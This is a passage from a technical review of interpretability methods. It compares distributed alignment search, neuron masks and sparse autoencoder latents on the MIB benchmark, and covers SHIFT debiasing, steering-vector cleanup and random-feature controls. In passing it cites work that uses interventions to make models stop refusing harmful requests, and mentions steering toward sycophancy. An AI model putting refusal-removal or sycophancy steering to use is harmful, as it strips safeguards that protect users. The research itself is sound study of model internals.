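| RAVEL, language | Llama 3.1 | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

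Averaged across layers, latents scored below neurons in all 16 rows. The gap averages about 10 points on the multiple-choice tasks and about 3 on RAVEL. DAS beat neurons in every row except the carry in Gemma 2, where every method did badly. The track also covers indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, but has no entry for latents there. On that task, DAS and neuron masks almost tied on one variable, and DAS scored higher on the other.

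The best-layer figures are less reliable than the averages, because taking the highest of 26 or more scores tends to select one that was raised by chance. The order test for the colour questions in Gemma 2 has only 122 usable pairs, so a single score has a standard error of about 4 points. The gap between 84 and 65 is much too large to be chance, but a gap like the one between 72 and 71 on RAVEL is too small to distinguish from it.

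According to an appendix to the benchmark, every swap of latents was an additive intervention that kept the base input's reconstruction error. Damaged reconstructions therefore cannot explain the low scores. However, the swaps could not transfer any part of a variable that lay in the error, whereas DAS and neuron masks can transfer any part of the activation.

DAS learned 16 dimensions for the order and the carry, half of the residual stream for the letter, and an eighth of it for RAVEL's attributes. The colour questions had only about 300 training examples, compared with about 30,000 for RAVEL. Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively for the best settings of any method, and they used existing dictionaries from Gemma Scope and its counterpart for Llama.

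### Newer searches on the same benchmark

Unrestricted search has improved since then. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a public competition on MIB, run by the BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models. One team entered the causal-variable track, with two extensions of DAS. The larger one adds a small non-linear network during training, while the simpler one adds only a tanh function, which squeezes each number to between −1 and 1.

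On RAVEL in Llama 3.1, the simpler version raised the layer average from 75 to 84 for the continent, from 58 to 70 for the country and from 63 to 72 for the language. The larger version did about as well. Neither version helped much on the colour questions, where DAS already scored highly, and the simpler one did not help with the carry.

Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear maps are expressive enough to find variables that the model does not have, a problem Sutter and colleagues demonstrated. The team submitted no control for this. The warning is less pressing here because extra capacity barely improved accuracy and the larger version's network operates only during training. If the final swap is linear, the gain may come from finding a better linear subspace rather than from a map that computes the answer itself.

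*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) gives a general method for intervening through reversible non-linear maps, but tests it only on making models stop refusing harmful requests and does not compare it with DAS or latents.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) showed that much of a lead over the published DAS scores can come from training alone. Like DAS, its method learns a linear subspace by interchange, but the researcher lists the possible answers and the training target is the model's own probabilities over that list, so nobody has to supply the correct answer for each pair. On ARC in Llama 3.1, the method averaged 97 for the letter and 80 for the order, compared with 88 and 74 for published DAS.

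But the published DAS was trained only on the benchmark's fixed list of pairs and with fewer updates. Muratore and Mathis retrained it with a matched budget at one site, layer 17 of Gemma 2, for the order in the colour questions. DAS then scored 91.7%, and their own method scored between 89.0% and 92.0% depending on a setting in its loss. In a separate test at this site, drawing the source prompts from a smaller pool lowered their method's accuracy from 89.9% to 84.2%. Changing the training data can therefore shift accuracy by about as much as some of the gaps between feature types in MIB.

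This finding does not explain why DAS beats latents. Muratore and Mathis copied the latents' scores from MIB and did not retrain those masks. More data might help the masks too, or it might help DAS more and widen the gap.

### How close the RAVEL scores are to doing nothing

Muratore and Mathis also swapped random subspaces of the same size as those DAS used. In Gemma 2, the random subspaces averaged 61% for the continent, 50% for the country and 55% for the language, compared with 64%, 49% and 53% for the masked latents. In Llama 3.1, the latents again scored slightly higher than the random subspaces for the continent and slightly lower for the country and language.

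A random eighth of the residual stream rarely changes the answer. It therefore passes nearly all the prompts whose answer should stay the same, plus the prompts where the two cities share the attribute. If about 22% of pairs share a continent, this gives 61%. Latents look almost as good as neurons on RAVEL largely because neither is far above this floor. At their best layers the latents did exceed the random scores, by 4 to 10 points in five of the six cases, so they are not useless. (A frozen dictionary of random directions would be a stricter control, since a mask could choose among those too.)

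The multiple-choice tasks separate the methods more clearly because the random score for the order is 33%, which leaves much more room between failure and success.

An average can also hide which inputs a method works on. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sorts inputs by whether swapping a variable between them works in both directions. It builds a graph that links every pair of inputs that passes this test, then searches for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.

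They first tried this on a GPT-2 small model that they had trained to compute "(A and B) or C". DAS found a location where swapping seemed to transfer the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. Sorting the inputs showed that the swap worked when "A and B" was false. In those cases the answer depends only on C, so the location could hold C alone and still score well for the full answer. An intermediate IIA can therefore come from a location that perfectly represents a different variable.

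Li and colleagues used multi-task DAS on RAVEL to find a subspace for a city's language in Llama 3.1. Its IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%. Sorting produced a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, and a large remainder where the swap mostly failed. Li and colleagues describe the subspace as faithful within these groups. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the language as English, so a swap that did nothing would also pass. The subspace's failure to carry one language over to another is more informative.

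This work used SAE latents as inputs to classifiers, one of which predicted a city's group with 90% accuracy. In another task, the model had to recall which of ten people had done something, and copying the whole vector worked mainly for people near the start or end of the list. A classifier using latents picked out inputs on which this swap worked 98% of the time, compared with 90% for inputs chosen by a rule based on position. Latents can therefore help researchers find where a hypothesis holds, even if they are poor units for the swap itself.

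### Missed structure or refused illusions

All these comparisons rank methods by IIA or a closely related metric, which DAS trains its directions to increase. Learned masks are also trained to increase it, but they can only select from directions trained separately for reconstruction, so it would be surprising if DAS did not score highest. None of the comparisons measures how often a method reports a variable that the model does not use. A search that scored 90% on ten variables the model uses and 90% on ten it does not use would rank above a search that scored 70% on the first ten and failed on the others.

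Latents can therefore score lower either because the dictionary lacks something the model uses or because it excludes a direction the model does not use. On the multiple-choice tasks, most of the evidence suggests the first explanation.

At the last token of the last layer, copying the whole vector has to give the source's letter, because the model computes its answer from that vector. In Gemma 2 this swap scores 100% and neuron masks reach 99%, but latents never exceed 90% at any layer. Since the whole-vector swap involves no illusion here, the missing points must come from the error term, which stays at its base value, or from a mask that training failed to open fully. For the order variable, the best score for latents is also below the best score for the whole vector in all four rows. On Gemma 2's colour questions, for example, latents reach 65% and the whole vector reaches 77%.

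The intervention site also matters. Chaudhary and Geiger intervened on the residual stream, as did Mueller and colleagues in every test that included latents. Makelov and colleagues found their illusion inside an MLP layer that the real signal bypassed, but DAS found a well-supported direction in the same model's residual stream. Excluding that illusion can therefore explain little of the dictionaries' deficit in these comparisons. The comparisons also never tested dictionaries at the sites where the restriction should help most.

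Some direct evidence indicates that DAS's direction for the order is real. Overfitting was a serious possibility, because 16 dimensions in Gemma 2 amount to about 36,600 adjustable numbers and the colour questions supplied only about 300 examples. But Muratore and Mathis retrained the DAS subspace on questions with capital letters, froze it, and tested it on pairs of prompts that both used lowercase letters. It moved the answer to the right position on all 150 pairs, compared with 33% for a random subspace. It also worked well when only the source prompt used digits. When the base prompt used digits, DAS and the other learned subspaces worked on fewer than half of the pairs, so the model seems to rely on something else too when it answers with a digit.

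Other rows give more support to the sceptical reading of DAS. For the carry in Llama 3.1, DAS averaged 54% and latents 38%, but Mueller and colleagues doubt that DAS had found a carry. DAS did well on pairs designed to differ only in the carry, but the tens digit of the answer always changes with the carry in those pairs, so a direction for the tens digit also passes the test. When the researchers drew pairs at random, which breaks this link, DAS failed completely. The reported score averages over both kinds of pair, so a method gains points for finding the wrong variable. Latents may have scored lower because they did not include that direction, but one cannot tell from the scores.

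MIB can also give a higher score to the subspace that is less faithful to the model. Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace on the correct answers to ARC questions and another on Gemma 2's own answer probabilities. When Gemma 2 gets the source question wrong, a good swap should transfer that wrong answer. The second subspace did this on 85.9% of pairs and the first on 72.1%. The first still scored slightly higher on MIB (71.5% against 70.0%), because MIB uses only questions that the model answers correctly.

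The evidence is weaker for RAVEL and for GPT-2 small. Scores on RAVEL are so close to the floor that a 3-point deficit doesn't support either interpretation. In GPT-2 small, DAS may lead partly because it was trained on all 40 cities. But that cannot explain why three of the four SAEs also scored lower than a mask over neurons, because neuron directions, like SAE features, were fixed in advance.

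MIB's circuit track compares methods for finding circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out a task. For that track, Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer to use a circuit they had chosen, so they could check which connections each method got right and which it wrongly included. The causal-variable track has no such model. Building one would mean training some networks to use a variable and others to solve the same task without it, then counting how often DAS, neuron masks and latent masks detect the variable in each group.

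## Where restricting to dictionary features has removed spurious signals

The best evidence in favour of dictionaries comes from experiments that use one to remove an unwanted signal the researchers could name from the start. In the comparisons with neurons and DAS, nobody knew in advance which signals a good method should reject.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Their method, SHIFT, tries to remove the reliance on gender without using any labelled examples that separate it from profession:

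1. Train a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations near the end of the model, averaged over each biography's tokens.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much each latent affects the classifier. The dictionaries cover the embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens before the first layer) and the later attention, MLP and residual-stream vectors. In this case, 67 latents had a large enough effect.
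3. Have a person inspect the texts that activate each latent most, and the tokens whose probabilities change most without it. The person judged 55 latents irrelevant to profession.
4. Set those 55 latents to zero.
5. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data.

For example, the person rejected a latent that fired on female-related words in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", and kept one that fired on "nurse" and "RN".

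The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced test data. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so the ideal is 50. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Remove 55 neurons, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
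| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Remove 55 latents, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The concept bottleneck classifies each biography only by how similar its activation is to the activations of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". SHIFT did better, and with retraining it matched a classifier trained on balanced data.

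This result is impressive because gender and profession agree on every training example, so a supervised search limited to those examples, such as DAS, could not tell them apart. The dictionaries could separate them because they were trained on general text, in which the two vary independently.

But the classifier did rely on gender, and the latents that Marks and colleagues removed did affect its answers, so gender was not a spurious finding in the sense that matters for a causal search. SHIFT shows that a dictionary can separate correlated concepts, but it doesn't test whether a dictionary excludes directions that the model never uses.

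The comparison with neurons is also uneven. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because people could not interpret them. On a scale from 0 to 100, machine learning researchers rated the interpretability of the most influential latents at 81.5 on average, and that of the most influential neurons at 36.0. The neuron row in the table therefore uses labels that SHIFT did not need, which should favour neurons. However, 55 neurons probably account for much less of the model's behaviour than 55 latents. In the subject–verb experiment, about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of the model's performance, while far fewer latents and error terms accounted for most of it.

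Human judgement also contributed, though it is hard to say from the table how much. Marks and colleagues call the person's choices highly informative because they did as well as choices made with balanced labels. However, both selections took 55 latents from the same 67, so they must share at least 43, and two random selections would share about 45. Removing a random 55 of the 67 would have been a useful check. The worst-group figures are better evidence for the person's judgement, since that selection scored 13 points higher.

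### What later tests of SHIFT found

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark. They used one dictionary instead of many, added a dataset of Amazon reviews, and tested Gemma-2-2B as well as Pythia-70M. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took the person's place. Its agreement with their own labels was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their score measures how much of the gap to an unbiased classifier the removal closes:

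$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{before}}}.$$

By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment closed 86% of the gap before retraining, and removing neurons closed 44%. Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries reduced the bias in both models. Scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81 across dictionaries, so the judge had little effect on which dictionaries scored best. But the fast version without a judge uses labels for the unwanted signal to choose the latents, so it loses SHIFT's main advantage, which is that nobody has to know beforehand what the unwanted signal is.

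A replication on the AI Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, suggests that the original task was too easy. The replication separated the 10 embedding latents from the other 45 and also tested the effect of deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training.

| Change | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all 55 latents | 88.5 | 76.0 |
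| Remove only the 10 embedding latents | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Remove only the other 45 | 84 | 58.5 |
| Delete gendered words and train on layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |

An embedding depends only on the token itself, so removing an embedding latent is much like deleting certain words. Most of SHIFT's improvement therefore did not require the dictionary to isolate information that the model had computed using context. Deleting words, which needs no dictionary, also did about as well as SHIFT with retraining. But when the classifier was on layer 4, as SHIFT's was, deleting words gave only 86.5%.

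Removing the 45 deeper latents alone still raised the worst group's accuracy from 24.4% to 58.5%. A person who reads the latents could also notice a correlation that nobody had thought of, whereas deleting gendered words requires someone to suspect gender already. Whether SHIFT works where deleting words fails is still an open question that can't be settled with this dataset.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the benchmark version, which it calls Spurious Correlation Removal, and found problems with using it to rank dictionaries. On a public dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, the average score was 0.17 when the test removed 10 latents and 0.35 when it removed 500. In newly trained dictionaries, the score for 500 latents fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. Even with 10 latents, the score fell for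 two of the four dictionaries. On artificial data with known features, dictionaries that matched the true features less well scored higher when many latents were removed.

Karvonen and colleagues had seen scores rise during training, but they trained on about 200 million tokens, while Chanin trained on 1.5 billion. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use the score to evaluate dictionaries. The original classifier still became less biased, but a high score on this test is poor evidence that a dictionary's latents match what the model represents.

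### Cleaning up steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's activations to make some behaviour more likely. The simplest way to compute one is to subtract the mean activation on examples without the behaviour from the mean on examples with it, but the vector then also captures anything else that differs between the two sets.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, try to reduce this contamination with a dictionary. They score each latent *j* by

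$$s_j = \frac{|\bar a_j^{+} - \bar a_j^{-}|}{(\sigma_j^{+})^2 + (\sigma_j^{-})^2},$$

where the numerator is the difference between the latent's average activity on the two sets and the denominator adds up its variances. A latent scores highly if it separates the sets consistently. They multiply the activity of the top *k* latents by a factor *m* between 10 and 100, leave the rest unchanged, decode, and add back the reconstruction error. They then compute the steering vector from the new activations.

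Despite the name, this denoising does not remove anything. For a difference in means *v*, the new vector works out as

$$v' = v + (m-1)\sum_{j \in \text{top-}k} (\bar a_j^{+} - \bar a_j^{-})\,d_j,$$

which is the old vector plus a magnified copy of the part that the selected latents explain. The noise is still there but makes up a smaller share.

Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts: sycophancy, corrigibility (accepting changes by users), a preference for immediate rewards, positive product reviews, left-leaning political speech and positive tweets. Each had 50 test prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers. The success rate is the number of extra answers that show the behaviour, as a percentage of the prompts. These are the averages over the six concepts:

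| Model | Type of vector | Original | With amplified latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Linear probe | 9.7 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Difference in means | 19.0 | 25.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Linear probe | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference in means | 9.0 | 10.0 |

In Llama, the success rate rose for every concept, by 2 to 16 points. In Gemma, the average gain for the difference in means was 3 answers out of 300. The Llama gains may be somewhat inflated, because Zhao and colleagues tried 35 combinations of *k* and *m* and don't describe using separate prompts to choose among them. The magnified vector is also longer than the original, so part of the gain could come from a stronger intervention unless both vectors are scaled to the same length.

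The closest thing to a control in these experiments was amplifying the latents outside the top *k*. This usually lowered the success rate, so the ranking does carry some information. But with *k* = 50, the Llama experiment compares 50 latents with more than 131,000. The experiments did not amplify *k* random latents or *k* principal components. Both controls would be easy to build. *SAEBench* (2025) already treats principal components as latents in its comparisons, and *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) removes random sets of matching size as a control.

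### Adding latents that the examples missed

A small set of examples may also fail to activate latents that belong to the concept. In *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to correct both problems with only 50 pairs of examples per concept. They started from a difference in means in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and listed the latents that were more active on the positive examples. GPT-4o-mini classified each latent as relevant or irrelevant to the concept based on its description, rejecting 104 on average and keeping about 8. Wang and colleagues then subtracted a weighted sum of the rejected directions and added about 10 new latents whose descriptions resembled those of the kept latents.

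Over five concepts with 50 test questions each, the average success rates were:

| Steering vector | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No steering | 37.6% |
| Difference in means | 45.6% |
| With irrelevant latents subtracted | 49.2% |
| With related latents added | 52.8% |
| With both changes | 56.4% |

Subtracting latents, the step most like restricting a search, produced 9 more successes in 250 answers, and adding latents produced 18 more. The larger gain therefore came from directions that were not identified from the labelled examples. A language model selected them by judging whether their descriptions fitted the concept. As in SHIFT, much of the useful information came from whoever judged the latents.

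Wang and colleagues tuned the method's settings separately for each concept. For corrigibility they report a success rate of 98%, the highest among 25 combinations of two weights. The average over all 25 was 90.4%, compared with 86% for the plain difference in means and 94% for fine-tuning. They didn't compare their judge with a filter that subtracts 104 randomly chosen latents or one that keeps only a few principal components. They used principal component analysis only to find a steering direction.

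Neighbour selection is a way to look for the missing parts of a split concept without a judge. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* starts with the latents that score highest on a statistical measure and adds others with similar decoder directions, weighting each by its similarity. The experiments covered four scoring methods, two models and three tasks: sentiment, reducing toxicity, and handling conflicts between a prompt and the model's own knowledge. Success rates rose in all 24 combinations, but only by 1.4 points on average.

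The scoring methods build their steering vectors from selected latents alone. Even before adding neighbours, they did better than an ordinary difference in means, which has no such restriction, in five of the six combinations of model and task. The largest gap was on sentiment in Llama2-7B, where the best scoring method reached 65.6% and the unrestricted vector 45.0%. Restricting a steering vector to selected latents can therefore improve it, at least when the researcher can choose many of them.

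A partly random test gives reason to doubt how the latents were selected. The researchers kept the top 50 latents and drew another 50 at random from those ranked 51st to 150th. They made 32 sets this way, and some did better than the original top 100. A few would do so by chance, but the result fits the earlier evidence that a latent's association with a behaviour is a poor guide to its effect.

### Training the dictionary on steering vectors

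All these methods use a dictionary trained on general text. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one on steering vectors. Hiramatsu and colleagues match each activation from a positive example with the most similar activation from the negative examples and take the difference, which gives one small steering vector per token. They then train an SAE with few latents on these differences, steer a model along each learned direction, and ask language models to describe what changed. They also use language models to filter out directions that are irrelevant, don't behave as described or duplicate one another.

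In one experiment, researchers built an "unsafe" steering vector using unsafe answers as positive examples and safe answers as negative ones. The vector contained components related to refusing requests, and removing these changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. A single steering vector can evidently mix several behaviours, some of which work against its purpose.

But this dictionary lacks the independence from the labels that made the restriction attractive. It is trained only on differences between two labelled sets, so anything that correlates with the label is in its training data too. For example, the vector for medical questions comes from comparing a biomedical dataset with general instructions, and the two probably differ in style as well as subject. The SAE may separate style from subject, but someone still has to decide which of them is the concept.

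### Better steering and truer localisation

Steering experiments measure only how much a vector changes the output. In the three-neuron network, adding one unit along (1, 0, 1)/√2, the direction of its activations, raises the output by about 0.71. Adding one unit along the spurious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises it by 1.41, and along the dormant second neuron by 2. Ranking these directions by steering effect would therefore put them in the wrong order, with the direction of the activations last.

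A cleaner vector may well steer a language model better because it is closer to the model's own representation, but it could also do so because its latents are good at promoting certain words. Arad and colleagues found that the latents that steer well are often not the ones that detect a concept in the input. Better steering is therefore compatible with better localisation, but showing that localisation has improved would require interchange interventions on the cleaned direction.

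### The French latent in Gemma 3

A latent can have a strong and specific effect and still be described wrongly. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single French-specific latent in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's production of French. The model still understood French, and its results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, stayed intact. The latent affects whether the model writes French, but the knowledge needed to read it must be somewhere else, so it would be wrong to say that the latent stores the model's French or that removing it makes the model forget the language.

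Other work fits this division. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing one latent can switch the language of a Gemma model's output with up to 90% success while largely preserving the meaning. *Translation Heads* (2026) finds a similar split among the attention heads of Gemma 3 12B. Removing the 1% of heads tied to language made the model's French translations lapse into English and other languages, whereas the output stayed in French but lost parts of the content when a different 1%, tied to translation, was removed.

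Removing a latent also tests its effect in only one direction. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 22 latents in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 that had appeared in all four of its searches for translation latents. Only one in each model improved translation when amplified and harmed it when removed. Another would have looked like the clearest translation latent from removal alone, which cut translation scores by 8 to 15 points, but amplifying it also lowered them slightly.

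Correcting the description of the French latent requires prompts for which the rival descriptions predict different results, such as a French text with a question to answer in English. If the latent held the model's knowledge of French, suppressing it should ruin the English answers as well as the French output. A comparison with random latents would not correct the description, because the latent's effect on French output is real.

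## Testing findings against random features

Comparing the latents a search chose with random ones shows whether the choice mattered, though not what the latents represent. A restricted search needs this comparison because a large dictionary offers so many combinations of directions that even randomly chosen latents may succeed. A dictionary of random directions may also succeed. It is as independent of the labels as a trained dictionary, so if it does equally well, the trained features cannot be the reason for the success.

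*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. Because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests, it found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper recommends a similar check for language models, running the whole analysis on a copy of the model with random weights to see whether it still finds something.

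The paper also gives a reason not to expect too much from a dictionary. When many explanations fit the same data, a dictionary helps by allowing fewer of them. But when a network has several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, the paper recommends more targeted interventions. It describes these redundant pathways as the main weakness of causal methods, including interchange interventions.

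It is also not enough for the selected latents to be easy to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that the latents were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers.

### Choosing a fair random set

In a random-K control, the researcher repeats the test, replacing the selected latents with the same number of randomly chosen ones. The result depends heavily on which latents the random set is drawn from. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents, of which 128 differ between the base and the source. A random set of 10 from the whole dictionary will contain none of the 128 on about 92% of pairs, so it will usually change nothing, and almost any selection would do better.

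A fairer control draws only from latents that differ between the two inputs. If there are *A* of these and the random set contains *K* of them, each has a chance of *K*/*A* of being in the set, and the average change to the activation is

$$\frac{K}{A}\,(\hat{x}_s - \hat{x}_b).$$

A random set of 64 of the 128 latents moves the reconstruction halfway to the source on average, which may be enough to change the answer. Large selections are therefore hard to distinguish from random ones. One mask for RAVEL's country attribute selected 12,900 of about 65,000 latents. A random set of that size would move the reconstruction about a fifth of the way, even if the researcher drew it from the whole dictionary.

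### Causal sparse distillation

Causal sparse distillation, introduced earlier, is the most direct test of the proposal. A small set of latents from a frozen dictionary (the student) has to imitate swaps made in the DAS subspace (the teacher). Recovery is the share of the teacher's effect that the student reproduces. As a control, researchers measure recovery again with random sets of the same number of latents.

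*A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces* reports synthetic tests covering 16 settings. In these tests, this method found the right latents, while learned masks failed. The method's F1 with correlated distractors was 1.00. The teacher may help because its behaviour gives the search more to match than the correct answer alone.

The two geometric predictors of recovery described earlier had an R² of 0.89. This figure comes from predicting each site with a formula fitted to the other sites in Gemma and Qwen models. Sites in the same model may resemble one another, so *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces* also left out one whole model at a time. The R² was then 0.80, which is still high. The definition of R² explains how model size could score −2.00:

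$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Predicting recovery from model size gave three times the squared error of guessing the average recovery. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a larger model will be easier or harder to describe with a few latents.

Random-K controls compare the selected latents with random sets of the same size. On multiple-choice questions, the selected latents did better than the random ones in some cases. On RAVEL, some cases had high recovery, but random sets did about as well. Both papers conclude that high recovery alone is not evidence of a meaningful selection. This also limits the usefulness of the geometric predictors, which predict recovery but not whether a selection beats a random one.

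The MIB scores suggest why RAVEL is so easy for random sets. In Gemma 2, masked latents averaged 64% for the continent and DAS averaged 75%, so a plain ratio gives the latents 85% of DAS's score. But random subspaces scored 61%, which is already 81% of it. A better measure subtracts the random score first:

$$\frac{\text{selected} - \text{random}}{\text{DAS} - \text{random}}.$$

By this measure, the latents recover only 21% for the continent. For the order variable in the colour questions, latents score 51%, DAS scores 77% and random subspaces score about 33%. The plain ratio is 66%, lower than for the continent, but the corrected ratio is 41%, which is higher. These figures come from learned masks and random subspaces, so they illustrate the problem but don't reproduce the distillation results.

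Latents trained to imitate a DAS direction may beat random latents even if the direction itself is misleading. If the direction works only by activating a dormant pathway, latents that imitate it perfectly will activate the same pathway. Researchers therefore need to check the DAS subspace before they treat recovering it as a success.

### Selected latents against random ones

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, compared two kinds of random control. They fine-tuned three language models on synthetic medical notes that contained names, patient IDs, phone numbers and email addresses. They then trained SAEs at three layers of each model, giving 36 combinations of model, layer and type of information. For each combination, they chose the latent whose suppression most reduced the log-probability of the correct private information.

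Seventeen of the 36 latents seemed to work when judged by log-probability alone. Lee and colleagues then also required that the correct tokens fall in the model's ranking, and that the effects on both log-probability and ranking be at least five times as large as those of a random direction of the same length. Only one latent passed. Lowering the factor from a demanding five to two let only two more pass.

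Their stricter control replaced the selected latent's direction with that of another latent from the same dictionary, at the same tokens and with the same length. For names at layer 8 of Llama, the selected latent had easily outperformed random vectors, but 14 of 20 random latents had a stronger effect than the selected one. For names at layer 20 of Gemma, all 20 did. Random vectors are a weak control because they lie almost at right angles to the directions in which activations normally vary. The selected latent passed the stricter control only for names at layer 16 of Llama, where none of the 20 random latents had a comparable effect.

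Lee and colleagues also report that 146 of 150 latents chosen by their activity were indistinguishable from a random direction in a mediation test, but their threshold could miss substantial effects. They compared the effect remaining after removing the latent with the effect remaining after a random edit, and counted the two as different only if one was more than twice the other. If the random edit did nothing, removing a latent could eliminate 40% of the effect, leaving 60%, and the latent would still count as indistinguishable.

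*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained SAEs at two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and selected latents that fired unusually often before a particular token. Removing such a latent should harm predictions of that token more than other predictions. This happened for 45% of the selected latents, compared with 0.5% of controls with matched activity. The selection clearly mattered, but more than half of the selected latents did not have the expected effect. The selection rule had rejected all 16 artificial null features, so a rule can reject every null and still accept many latents that lack the expected causal role.

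### Dictionaries with random parts

A random-K control tests the choice of latents within a dictionary. To test whether the dictionary's learned directions matter, researchers need to repeat the search with a random dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this after testing SAEs on artificial data.

The artificial data contained 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent was above 0.8. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

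When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the top-k SAE recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Feature frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, so the most frequent 8% account for about 55% of all activations. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance without learning the rare features, and it could easily miss a concept such as a single country.

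Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, though. When all features were equally frequent, the same three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while the top-k SAE recovered 99.9%. The test may also be harder than real conditions because it has one active feature for every 5 dimensions, whereas the SAEs in the main comparison on Gemma have one active latent for every 14.

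On real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that were partly random:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions that latents write stay at their random starting values.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at or above 0.8.
- In the frozen encoder, the directions that latents read stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

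They trained these dictionaries on 500 million tokens at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. For causal editing, they used RAVEL and learned a mask to select the latents to swap. The table gives the results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three seeds. The probe predicts a concept from a single latent.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probe accuracy | Causal editing |
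|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure. The 0.73 for causal editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder and the 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and no single baseline comes close to trained SAEs on every measure.

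The frozen decoder is the most important row for a causal search because its write directions are completely random. It scored between 0.57 and 0.62 in single runs at different sparsity levels. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, so the frozen decoder's advantage over no edit in the table is only about a quarter of the trained dictionary's. At this layer, trained dictionaries did significantly better than every version with a fully frozen encoder or decoder. Part of the gap may come from poor reconstruction rather than bad directions, since the frozen decoder leaves 43% of the variance unexplained.

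The other two sites add little evidence, because the trained dictionaries there barely beat an edit that changes nothing. They scored 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma and 0.53 in Llama, so it is not surprising that random dictionaries come close.

### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

The soft-frozen decoder did match the trained one in causal editing, so the interpretation of this result depends on how much the soft-frozen decoder can learn. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it can learn very little. For any given feature, the chance that even one of the 73,728 starting directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it is below $10^{-315}$.

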